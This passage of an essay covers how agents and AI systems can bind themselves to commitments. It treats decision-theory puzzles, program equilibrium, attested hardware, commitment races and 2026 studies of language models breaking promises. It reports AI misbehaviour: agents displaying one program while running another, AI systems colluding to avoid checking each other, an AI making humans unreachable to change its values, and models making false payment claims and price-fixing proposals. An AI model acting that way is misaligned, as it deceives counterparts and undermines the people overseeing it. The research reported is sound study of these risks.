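If the predictions are always right, an agent benefits from being disposed to take one box in the original problem only if that problem comes up at least slightly more often than the Revenge. A reader of Schwarz's post replied that it comes up far more often, because people constantly decide whether to trust others by judging what they would do, and hardly anyone rewards people for being untrustworthy. Another commenter questioned whether ordinary cases have this structure, since most people also care about integrity and about each other. The reply about trust seems right for promises, because lenders and drivers look for people who will pay, and a program that other people can read will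 meet many more such lenders and drivers than demons.

### Bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill devised a case called Bomb to show that this way of deciding can be absurd. In one version, you are the last person in the universe and must take one of two transparent boxes. The right-hand box will cover your living room in glitter, which takes a few hours to clean up. The left-hand box contains a bomb that will burn you to death. A predictor, long dead, put the bomb there because he expected you to take the right-hand box. If he had expected you to take the left-hand box, he would have left it empty. He was wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases.

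Functional decision theory recommends taking the left-hand box even when the bomb is visible. Someone who would do this almost certainly finds the box empty and avoids the cleaning. If the cleaning takes three hours, committing to the left-hand box before the prediction makes sense unless burning to death is worse than 3 × 10²⁴ hours of cleaning. But the person in the room can see the bomb, can no longer gain anything from the prediction, and can save their life by taking the other box and cleaning up the glitter. MacAskill thinks this refutes the theory.

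Defenders reply that people who choose this way almost never face the bomb, so judging the policy by the one case where it goes wrong is misleading. They add that anyone who found themselves in the room should suspect they had misunderstood the situation, though this mostly avoids the example. A more conciliatory reply is that functional decision theory describes which commitments are worth making but leaves open whether keeping them is rational when the time comes to act. On that reading, the person in the room is unlucky and bound by their commitment, much like someone who must now carry out a threat that failed to deter.

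Part of the dispute disappears for an agent that can rewrite itself. A causal agent that knew about the game before the prediction would also install the disposition to take the left-hand box, and if its rule governed later rewrites, it too would take that box and burn. The theories still disagree about an agent that never had the chance to install anything. It seems hard to tell that agent to die for a commitment it did not make. The traveller who never explicitly promised anything is in a formally similar position, but he was rescued because the driver expected him to pay, whereas the person facing the bomb has received nothing.

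### Possibilities the agent had missed

The person in the Bomb case knew every possible outcome in advance and was merely unlucky. Real agents also make commitments without considering everything that might happen, and an agent that can hold itself to its commitments may hold itself to a foolish one.

An updateless agent can still learn, but it settles in advance how its actions will depend on what it observes. Suppose someone tosses a coin and asks you for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, he gives you $1,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being a person who would pay is worth $450 on average. An updateless agent that sees heads knows it has lost, but pays because that was the best plan beforehand. It can plan this way only for observations and explanations that it has thought of.

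Open-minded updatelessness is a proposal for what an agent should do when it conceives of a possibility it had missed. The agent asks what probability it should have given that possibility at the outset, then does what it would have committed to on that basis. In ordinary learning, the agent would instead ask what is best given everything it now knows.

The proposal's main example is a game of chicken. A predictor chooses whether to dare or swerve, and then Alice chooses. Alice gets 0 if the predictor swerves and she dares, −1 if the predictor dares and she swerves, and −10 if they crash. She thinks the predictor is sensible and will swerve if he foresees that she would dare whatever he did, so she commits to daring. Then the predictor dares, and it occurs to her for the first time that some predictors might be crazy and dare no matter what.

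Suppose she should have given the predictor a probability p of being crazy from the start. Always daring was then worth −10p to her, and swerving in response to a dare was worth −1, so she should swerve if p is more than 10 per cent. If p was only 5 per cent, she should still dare, although she now has strong evidence that the predictor is crazy and that she is about to crash. A closed-minded agent would dare in both cases, because it would keep acting as if it had never thought of crazy predictors.

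Critics object that any such way to revoke a commitment weakens it. A sensible predictor who knows that Alice is open-minded can dare in order to make her think of crazy predictors. She then revises her plan and swerves, getting −1 where a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Other agents could do the same with threats, by inventing ever stranger strategies that she had not considered. One critic concluded that being able to revoke a commitment always loses value in a contest like this, and another that agents would still have the same incentive to race one another to commit.

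The proposal's defenders accept that Alice can be exploited but don't think this is a mistake. If she had thought of crazy predictors at the start, she would have planned to swerve, and a sensible predictor would have taken advantage of that too. If she revised her plans only when doing so would not let anyone exploit her, she would keep daring in this game and crash into every crazy predictor she met. No rule can both always avoid exploitation and always choose what would have been best with full awareness.

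The exit is less damaging to promises, because the test depends on what the agent would have committed to at the time. The traveller may think of many new reasons to keep his money once he is in town, but they release him only if they would have led him to make a different commitment at the roadside. Realising that the driver is rich would not release him, because she would still have left him there if she had expected him not to pay. He might be released if he realised that she worked for a free rescue service. But if a program that can rewrite itself leaves this test to its old optimiser, with its old goals, the optimiser has as much reason to find an overlooked possibility as it had to delete the rule in the car.

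## Binding software agents through visible code, contracts and hardware

The rescued program in the desert could make a credible promise because the driver could read all of its code, including the rule that governed later rewrites. If two programs can read each other's code, each can make its promise conditional on the other's promise without having to trust the other first.

### Programs that read each other

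Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, started from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. He applied it to a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once. Instead of choosing an action, each player submits a program. A computer then runs both programs and lets each read the other's text. Suppose the payoffs to each player are these:

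| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

When players choose their actions directly, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and each gets 1. Suppose instead that both submit the program "cooperate if the other program's text matches mine, otherwise defect". The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3.

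Neither player can gain by submitting a different program. If one of them changes a single character, the other's program detects the mismatch and defects. The player who made the change then gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating, instead of 3. A player can get 5 only by defecting while the other cooperates, but the other's program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, which would cooperate too. Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the same program back to papers from the 1980s.

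Holly Smith's worry that such conditional commitments might not commit anyone does not apply here, because comparing two files always gives an answer. The program also has no decision to reconsider when it acts, because it only compares the files and does what the result requires.

Tennenholtz proved that such programs can support many other outcomes, including very unequal ones. For example, both players could submit a program under which the first player always cooperates and the second cooperates only 40 per cent of the time. The first would get 1.2 on average and the second 4.2. The first player can't gain by submitting a different program, because the second player's program would then defect and leave the first with at most 1. Visible code can therefore enforce almost any bargain that gives both players more than mutual defection, but it doesn't determine which one they should choose.

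### Looser tests than matching text

Matching text is a fragile test because even an extra space makes two programs fail it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that if someone in another community writes a slightly different version of the program, the two versions will defect against each other.

A program can instead look for a proof of what the other will do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) introduced this approach, and Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied versions that can search only a limited number of proofs. Their program DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", checks every proof up to a fixed length and cooperates if one shows that the other program will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. No opponent can exploit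 DUPOC, because it cooperates only after proving that the other will too.

When DUPOC meets a copy of itself, the two cooperate if the limit on proof length is high enough. This is less obvious, because each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other does, so it seems that neither could begin. The argument uses Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, and runs roughly as follows.

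1. Suppose there is a short enough proof that both programs cooperate.
2. Each program would find it and would therefore cooperate.
3. So one can prove that if such a proof exists, both programs cooperate.
4. By Löb's theorem, whenever one can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", one can prove the statement itself.
5. So there is a proof that both cooperate. Both programs find it and cooperate.

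CUPOD, a program that seems friendlier, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Replacing "cooperate" with "defect" in the same argument shows that two copies of CUPOD defect against each other. If CUPOD can search only proofs of up to ten characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof of the defection is that short. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have formalized this theory in Lean, a system in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

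It may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network, because its behaviour depends on millions of numbers that are hard to interpret. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by having agents act through source code, which language models read and revise in response to each other. But language models read code only approximately, and an opponent can exploit that. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), language models wrote programs for one another to read, and both cooperative and deceptive strategies emerged.

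Another approach is to simulate the other program. In *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018), a program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. When two such programs play each other, each simulation starts another until one of them hits the ε case and cooperates. Every program further up the chain copies this, so both players cooperate. If ε is 5 per cent, the chain is 20 programs long on average. Against this program, one that always cooperated would earn 3, compared with 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1, or 1.2, for one that always defected and about 2.3 for one that defected half the time.

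With three players, each program must simulate two others. At the same ε, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations go. They also prove that without shared random numbers, simulation cannot reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's text matching can.

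In practice, agents may know only part of each other's code, or just that they come from the same company. Duclaux and colleagues gave programs partial information about their opponents in a prisoner's dilemma and found that more transparency led to more cooperation. They regard this as a warning, because some safety methods rely on AI systems to check or report one another, and systems that can make each other reliable promises may agree not to do so.

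### The code that runs

In Tennenholtz's model, the computer that compares the two texts also runs them. But an agent on its own machine could display the cooperative program and run another, which would earn it 5 instead of 3. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a proof that code is safe doesn't show that a given agent is running it.

If an agent can rewrite itself, its code may be genuine when the other party inspects it and different an hour later. If the main program takes instructions from a separate file, the agent can change its conduct by editing only that file. The other party therefore has to know what is running, and also that neither the program nor its instructions will change before the promise falls due.

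### Attested hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that runs code in isolation, so that even the machine's operating system cannot alter it. Phones use them to protect fingerprints and cryptographic keys. According to *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), they can also prove to a remote party that the expected program is running, a process called remote attestation.

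*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how a person can check which code a machine has loaded. The person sends the machine a fresh random number. The processor computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the code and settings it loaded. It signs the hash and the random number with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer. The person then checks that the signature is genuine, that the number is the one they just sent, and that the hash matches code that they have read or an auditor has approved.

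All of this assumes that the manufacturer is honest and that the key stays secret. SecurityWeek reported that researchers at Purdue and Georgia Tech had extracted such keys from Intel and AMD systems by placing a device between the processor and the memory. With stolen keys, an owner could run AI workloads outside the protected environment while appearing to run them inside it. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD intended to issue a fix. The attack requires physical access to the machine, but the agent's owner often has the best access and may also have the most to gain from breaking the promise. The evidence is therefore better if a neutral company houses the machine.

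The usual measurement also covers only what the processor loaded at the start. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a simulated system that compares an agent's model, tools and instructions with approved versions before the agent handles a request. The system does not repeat the check for agents that the request reaches later. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting instead that a running agent's actions stay within the limits of its authorised job. For a self-rewriting agent, a stricter solution would be to attest a small, fixed program that launches the agent and refuses to load any version that lacks the promise.

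Attestation cannot show that the code is good. *AI Identity* (2026) observes that protected hardware runs whatever code it receives and cannot verify that the agent's intent is legitimate. If the code is a neural network, the other party may know exactly which network is running without knowing what it will do.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) also note in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that if a commitment depends on changes to an agent's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, a user can escape it by shutting the agent down. Shutting an agent down would break its promise to pay on Friday, but not its promise to keep a secret.

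### Committing to forget

Attested hardware is a promising way for software agents to commit to forgetting, which people can hardly do at all. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) consider what an agent could gain by using information and then verifiably deleting it. They imagine a pill, X, that makes a player forget chosen facts. The player remembers taking the pill, and the other players see the player take it.

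In one of their examples, an American agent wants to sell the KGB a list of names. The KGB won't pay before checking the list, but once it has read the names, it has no need to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow identified this as a general problem in selling information. With an amnesia pill, the KGB can pay an intermediary first and then read the list. The seller gets the money if the KGB likes the list; otherwise the KGB takes the pill and gets a refund. An AI buyer could do the same by reading a file inside a protected environment that deletes the contents unless the sale goes through. The buyer then can't keep the information without paying, even though it would prefer to after reading the file.

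Forgetting can also replace a promise about prices. Suppose a shopkeeper meets the same customer on two days. The customer would pay up to v for one item each day, and the shopkeeper knows only that v is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the customer buys on the first day, the shopkeeper learns that v is high and raises the price. The customer foresees this and is more reluctant to buy. Schlegel and Sun work out the equilibrium.

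| | Price on day 1 | Price on day 2 | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper remembers | 0.3 | 0.6 after a sale, otherwise 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Shopkeeper forgets | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

A shopkeeper who remembers sells on the first day only to customers whose v is at least 0.6. They make up 40 per cent of customers and pay 0.9 over the two days. Another 30 per cent buy only on the second day, at 0.3. Average revenue is therefore 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.45. A shopkeeper who forgets sells to half the customers at 0.5 on each day, so his average revenue is 0.5. He still wants to earn as much as he can on the second day and is free to set any price, but he doesn't know which customers he could charge more.

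Schlegel and Sun also apply the pill to extortion. A gang demands money from a different business each day and kills owners who offer too little, to scare later owners out of doing the same. A single owner who forgets the earlier murders gains nothing, because the gang would still kill him as a warning to the rest. If all the owners take the pill together while the gang watches, the gang has no reputation left to protect and no way to build a new one, so it does better by accepting small payments.

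People can't take such a pill, but software might manage something close to it. Schlegel and Sun acknowledge that a program could keep a hidden copy of what it claims to have deleted, so they rely on protected hardware. Attackers have extracted secrets from such hardware by measuring its timing and memory use. Information can also leak through the permitted output. Even a "no" from the KGB's reader reveals something about the list. Schlegel and Sun suggest that several copies of a language model could check each other's reasoning for leaks. They also point to "one-time programs", which run once and then destroy their secrets, because the owner must not be able to restore the program from a backup and run it again. Forgetting also has a drawback, since a buyer that has forgotten a worthless file may not recognise it if offered it again.

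### Contracts, keys and courts

An agent can also put money where its later self cannot reach it. A smart contract is a program that holds funds on a blockchain, a shared record maintained by many computers, and pays them out when set conditions are met. Chan and colleagues describe how one agent could commit to pay another by publishing such a contract, which the second agent can read. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player gains 2 by defecting if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects. If each player deposits more than 2 and loses the deposit by defecting, both should cooperate, even if they can rewrite their own code, because the deposit does not depend on that code.

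However, Chan and colleagues point out that many agreements concern the physical world, and a smart contract is useless without a reliable digital source of information about it. The desert traveller could lock up his fare of 10 in a contract that pays the driver when he reaches town. If the contract relies on the location of his phone, he can avoid paying by throwing the phone out of the car. If it relies on the driver's report, she can collect the fare without taking him anywhere. The parties also have to decide whether they can cancel the contract by agreement. If they can, they may renegotiate, like the house seller who buys off the holder of the buyer's bet. If they can't, nobody can correct a mistake in the contract's code.

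Another way to bind a self-rewriting agent is to run it on a system that accepts new code only if someone else, the keyholder, has digitally signed it. In the car, the program would still prefer to delete its promise to pay, but it would have to ask the keyholder to sign the change.

This works only if the agent can't steal the key or hand its money to a second program that has no lock. The keyholder must also be able to tell a harmless update from one that removes the promise, which is hard if the update retrains a neural network. If the driver held the key, they could refuse urgent repairs until the traveller paid extra, while the agent's owner could approve removing the promise and share the gain. A neutral company with a reputation to protect would be safer, for the same reasons as with any other outside enforcer.

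Chan and colleagues note that AI agents are not legal entities, so nobody can sue one for breaking a contract. They suggest linking each agent to a person or company responsible for it, much as a licence plate links a car to its driver. The link can be private as long as the right authorities can trace it. The other party to a contract then has someone to sue, and the agent's owner has a reason to make sure the agent keeps the contract.

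A legal contract also resembles Tennenholtz's program because, as *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* observes, each side binds itself on condition that the other does. A court can interpret a vague promise or excuse a breach in an emergency, which a smart contract cannot. But liability constrains the agent only if its owner is identifiable, has assets, lives within reach of a court and still controls the agent. If the owner has lost control, a lawsuit may compensate the victim, but it will not change what the agent does.

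### What an AI agent can put at stake

The traveller could leave his watch with the driver because he owned it and would miss it. An AI agent may own nothing and so have nothing to forfeit. Its owner can post a deposit on its behalf, but this deters the agent only if it cares about the owner's money or the owner can control it.

Some agents already control property in practice, whatever the law says about ownership. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) describe Truth Terminal, a chatbot that managed its own Twitter account and cryptocurrency wallet and became a crypto millionaire. In Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free*, developers ran an agent in protected hardware so that it alone controlled its account and could send and receive cryptocurrency. Such an agent could back a promise by locking up its own funds as a deposit. This would work only if the agent valued the funds more than what it could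 gain by breaking the promise, and an agent that can rewrite itself might later stop caring about money.

Threatening to delete an agent is unlikely to influence it if an identical copy running elsewhere will pursue the same goals. Reputation is also a weak hostage if the agent can break its promise and return under a new name. Chan and colleagues mention attacks in which one person creates many false identities, and argue that links to real people would make such attacks harder.

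Something that only one program can hold makes a better hostage. An account whose password exists only inside one protected machine remains unique however many times someone copies the agent's code. Copies that share a name can also have more at stake than a single agent. If one of a thousand such copies cheats a driver out of 10, all the others may lose their next ride. This risk deters a copy that cares what happens to the others.

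### Commitment races

These tools strengthen commitments, including threats and unreasonable demands. Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that agents that care only about the consequences of their actions may rush to bind themselves. He calls them both bullies and cowards because they will threaten anyone likely to give in, and will themselves give in to a credible threat, however it came about. Whoever commits first can therefore coerce the other.

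The game of chicken illustrates the problem. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use a version with these payoffs:

| | Other dares | Other swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Dare | −9 | 5 |
| Swerve | 1 | 3 |

If one agent visibly commits to daring, the other does best to swerve, so the first gets 5 and the second gets 1. Suppose an agent can't yet see whether the other has committed, and thinks there is a chance c that it has. If it commits, its expected payoff is 5(1 − c) − 9c. If it waits, its expected payoff is c + 3(1 − c), assuming both agents swerve if neither commits. Committing is better if c is below one in six. If both agents think the chance is lower than that, both will commit and they will crash.

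According to Kokotajlo, an agent can influence others by being committed when they learn about it, and it can protect itself by committing before it learns about them. Both give it a reason to commit before it has thought very hard. Clock time is therefore not essential to the commitment race. Kokotajlo adds that adopting updateless choice amounts to making many commitments at once.

AI systems with good intentions may still clash if they define fairness differently. Kokotajlo imagines two systems that each commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share. One defines a fair share by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

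Suppose agents A and B are dividing a resource that is worthless to both if they fight over it. A's gain is the square root of its share, and B's is equal to its share. The Nash solution gives A 33 per cent and B 67, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 38 and B about 62. If each has locked in the rule that favours it, A insists on 38 per cent and B on 67. Their demands add up to 105 per cent, so each classifies the other as a bully and is bound to punish it.

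Kokotajlo argues that the race rewards advanced AI systems for committing before they are wise enough to foresee this. People rarely ruin themselves over threats, but they also find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas a program may only have to change its code. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks what would have happened if she had been able to commit to it. He is not certain that the problem is big.

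The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives a similar example in its April 2026 research agenda. Two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource, and each finds out too late that the other has done the same. They could instead demand 60 per cent and back down if they discovered an incompatible commitment. But an AI that would back down invites the other to demand more, so each may prefer to make its demand unconditional.

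### Making conflict less costly

The Center on Long-Term Risk hopes that AIs will use their ability to commit for safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the way agents bargain that leave every agent better off, no matter how they would otherwise have bargained. The agents agree only to make the outcomes less harmful, and then bargain as they would have before, so they don't have to agree on who should win.

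Sauerberg and Oesterheld construct one for their game of chicken. They add an option for the second player to concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never concede in the original game, because swerving is always better for him. But the two payoffs total 8, more than in any other outcome, and the players can share that total if they can commit to payments. The players agree to choose "dare" or "swerve" only as symbols, and to let the symbols determine what they really do.

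| Symbols chosen | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What the players do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Second concedes, first pays him 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Second concedes, first pays him 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Second concedes, first pays him 4 |

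Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the strategic situation stays the same. In both games, a player should dare only if he thinks the chance that the other will dare is below one in six. If the agreement had only reduced the loss from a crash to 2, he should dare whenever he put that chance below 40 per cent, so making conflict less harmful would have made it more likely.

A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob can give his AI agent the additional goal of preventing Alice from burning $100, and make it care about that as much as it cares about preventing the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with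 the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to build this into language models, using 101 scenarios with paired threats. Simply telling a model to adopt the goal worked poorly. Two other methods worked much better. One was fine-tuning, or further training, the older model GPT-3.5. The other used separate prompts to detect the new kind of threat, translate it into an ordinary one and respond to the translation, and it had the fewest side effects. However, Alice has to believe that the agent really cares about burnt money, which brings back the problem of showing her what the agent is running. Even then, she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat if the agent responds to both in the same way.

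Programs that read each other could also agree on a fallback. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), each program makes its usual demand, but if the demands clash and both programs allow it, they switch to an outcome that is better for both. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines one AI demanding 50 per cent and another 80, with a doomsday device as the threatened response to a clash. The AIs' programs could agree that each would try to seize control without using the device, so there would still be a conflict but it would be less destructive.

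An agent that expects such a fallback may demand more, just as an insured driver may take less care. Others will then refuse to take part unless they can see that the fallback hasn't inflated its demands. The agents may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. A surrogate goal may work only if the agent adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments, so an agent that has already locked in its demands, perhaps because it was in a race, may be too late.

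Outside control over an AI's ability to rewrite itself can also block a commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers a case in which developers forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The group suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any humans. The exception might be useful, but it would also give an AI that wanted to change its values a reason to make humans unreachable, or to persuade itself that they were.

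### A delay before commitments bind

Another proposal would slow the race to commit. Agents would register their commitments on a shared system, such as a blockchain, and could withdraw them during a fixed period before they became binding. Each agent would submit its final decision in a coded form that nobody could read until the deadline, so that confirming early gave no advantage. Only the agent that registered second could make its decision depend on the other's.

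Suppose both players in the game of chicken register a commitment to dare, and neither has seen the other's. Without the delay, they crash and each loses 9. With the delay, the second can submit "withdraw if the first does not". The first keeps its commitment and gets 5, while the second swerves and gets 1. Agents would still hurry to register because being first is an advantage, but they would have time to discover a clash before it became irreversible and to look for a bargain that suited both better.

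The system's main weakness is that agents don't have to use it. An agent that can bind itself immediately by rewriting its own code has no reason to wait, unless others refuse to recognise such commitments or punish agents for making them. Secrecy is also hard to enforce. The proposal would let anyone who learned an agent's decision early cancel its commitment, but an agent could announce its decision publicly and pay a trusted middleman to submit it in code, so nobody else would have the proof needed to cancel it. An agent that wanted to be feared might also refuse to withdraw after registering second, accepting one crash so that others would swerve for it in future.

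## Whether present AI models keep commitments

The agents in these proposals bind themselves with code, deposits or locked hardware. When a present-day language model promises something, it usually just writes a sentence, which removes none of its options. If this is a commitment at all, it depends on resolve. In 2026, several research groups measured how often models keep such promises, and what happens when models can rewrite the instructions they work under.

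### Announcements that pay to break

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six well-known one-shot games for groups of three to five. Every player publicly announced a move, learned the others' announcements, and then privately chose a real move, with no penalty for choosing a different move from the one announced.

In the public goods game, for example, players can each put up to five tokens into a shared pot, which grows before they divide it equally. Suppose there are four players, the pot doubles, and all four have announced that they will put in everything. If they all do, each ends up with 10 tokens. If one player keeps his five tokens and the others contribute as promised, he ends up with 12.5 and they get 7.5 each. He is in much the same position as the stranded traveller after reaching town. Nothing he does now can affect what the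 others choose, so he would lose 2.5 tokens by keeping his word and gain nothing.

Across all the games, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of scenarios on average. In the games with only two possible moves, they departed in more than 70 per cent of the cases where they could gain by doing so.

However, Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements to the models, so that every model would face the same scenarios, and tested every possible combination. Some of the announcements were not worth keeping. In one game, a bar is pleasant only if fewer than half the players go, so if everyone has announced that they will go, a player who stays at home does better and harms nobody. The figure of 56.6 per cent includes both this kind of case and free-riding on other people's tokens.

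Shi and colleagues expect that a model that breaks an announcement assigned to it would probably also break one it chose itself. This is plausible, but a model that could choose its announcement might announce only what it meant to do. A person who reads out a promise written by someone else has not resolved to do anything. The experiment is better evidence of how models treat non-binding public statements than of how firmly they hold to a decision.

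The researchers also had a language model rate the reasoning behind 20,428 departures. For most of the nine models, the reasoning usually gave no sign that they knew they were breaking a commitment. Written reasoning can leave things out, but the models seem to have rarely weighed the announcement and decided against it. They mostly worked out which move had the highest payoff, as if they had made no announcement.

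### Promises that lapse

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied promises that models made on their own initiative. The models, typically four at a time, ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year, each starting with $500. Their instructions told them to make a profit and did not mention honesty. They could send one another emails, money or goods.

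In 20 of these simulated years, 13 models wrote 2,583 emails to each other. The emails contained 525 promises of a transfer that the researchers could check against the simulator's records. The models kept about 34 per cent of these promises.

The models kept their promises more often in emails that Li and colleagues classified as misaligned because they contained false claims, manipulation, threats or attempts to fix prices. They kept 56.9 per cent of the 58 promises in these emails and 31.5 per cent of the 467 in neutral ones. All four models with enough promises of both kinds to compare showed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, kept 83 per cent of its promises in misaligned emails and 29 per cent in neutral ones. The difference may arise because a promise in a price-fixing proposal is part of a deal the sender is trying to make, while one in an ordinary email is little more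 than a courtesy, but the researchers did not test this.

Li and colleagues conclude that inability cannot explain the broken promises, because the same models followed through in the misaligned emails. This conclusion seems premature. The emails show that the models could make transfers, but an agent that promised a crate of drinks in March might have had none left in April. The records also don't show whether an agent changed its mind or forgot.

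Some agents had evidently lost track of what they had done, and an agent that wrongly believes it has already paid will see no reason to pay. The emails contained 137 false claims about past payments. The agents could have checked each claim in their bank ledgers, and in 73 per cent of cases the agent had looked at its ledger within the previous simulated day.

Other promises fail because the model has no way to carry them out. A chatbot that runs only when a user writes to it may still promise to remind her of something at nine tomorrow. At nine, no agent will be running to keep the promise or reconsider it. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call such a promise an empty commitment. In *Empty Commitments*, they gave models 293 requests of this sort, such as to report when a job finishes or to remember an allergy next time.

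With no tools and no information about when they would run, four small open models gave faulty answers in 45.9 per cent of cases, either promising something impossible or claiming to have already done it. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in 4.4 per cent of cases under the same conditions. That figure is less certain because GPT-6.1 Sol also judged the answers, including its own.

In other versions of the test, the models had a tool that could schedule a task. This tool is an external precommitment device because it lets the agent arrange the act now and leave nothing to decide later. Every model sometimes made the promise without using the tool, including GPT-6.1 Sol, which avoided most failures by declining or asking a question rather than by scheduling anything.

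Telling the small models that they could not act between messages cut their failures nearly in half when they had no suitable tool, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. A firmer instruction to use the right tool or refuse prevented most failures, but made the models refuse many requests they could have met. Checking each reply and rewriting the faulty ones worked better and led to fewer needless refusals.

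### Who can cancel a promise

An agent may break a promise it could have kept because it listens to someone who has no authority to release it. Suppose an AI office assistant has promised Alice that it will book a room once the agenda is final. Only Alice, or someone she has chosen to decide for her, can release the assistant from that promise. If another colleague tells it not to bother, it should keep the promise or ask Alice.

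In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six models in a simulated office chat. The researchers wrote the assistant's promise, then varied who tried to cancel it and how. An assistant can fail by dropping a promise it still owes or by carrying out one that Alice has cancelled. The table shows the results for assistants given no instructions about who may cancel a request.

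| Model | Drops a promise nobody cancelled | Acts after the requester cancels | Drops it on the word of a colleague or bot, without asking | Acts when a colleague revives a cancelled request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 69% | 18% | 94% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8% | 39% | 19% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 39% | 61% | 67% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 0% | 64% | 72% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36% | 8% | 58% | 72% |
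| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 0% | 28% | 8% |

Qwen3.5-9B typically acknowledged the cancellation, then booked the room anyway a few messages later when the agenda was ready. Larger models rarely did this, but they dropped promises too easily. When a colleague directly told them to drop the promise, Qwen3.8-27B did so in 89 per cent of cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83 per cent. GPT-6.1 Sol was more careful when the colleague only hinted, so its overall rate is lower.

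The first column is needed to interpret the third. Llama dropped promises about as often when nobody had cancelled them as when someone had, so it was mostly forgetting them rather than obeying the cancellation. Dropping a promise was also sometimes reasonable. One request left out the text that the assistant was supposed to post, and some models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, asked for it instead of posting.

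The seller in Schelling's house sale has to pay the buyer for a release. Most of these models would abandon a commitment without compensation if a bystander asked. For someone to rely on a model's promise, the model must both resist temptation and correctly identify who can release it from the promise.

A short instruction explaining who may cancel a request helped the larger models. GPT-6.1 Sol handled 81 per cent of cases correctly with it and 50 per cent without it. The instruction did not stop the smaller models from carrying out cancelled promises. GPT-6 Luna did so in 49 per cent of cases with the instruction and 21 per cent without it. Reminding a model whom it had promised also made this error more common in three of the four models compared. These models needed a record of whether they still owed the promise. GPT-6 Luna handled 83 per cent of cases correctly when it had the instruction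 and kept its own list of commitments, compared with 49 per cent with the instruction alone.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

The promises in these experiments were short texts in a conversation. A model may also work under a system prompt, a text that it reads before every conversation. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models from 2024 and 2025 tools to rewrite their own system prompts. A model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tested it in conversations, and either adopted it or declared that it had finished. It repeated this process, usually for up to 20 rounds. Stroganov asked the model to make itself better in some runs and happier in others, and set no goal in still others.

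Each model had nine runs, for 54 in total. Whether a model chose to stop depended more on which model it was than on the goal. GPT-4o stopped in only one of its nine runs, and when Stroganov let another run continue, the model was still making changes after 101 rounds.

Stroganov also tested whether the changes were improvements. For each question taken from a model's own tests, he generated one answer under the old prompt and one under the new. The same model, under the old prompt, then chose between them without being told which prompt had produced which answer.

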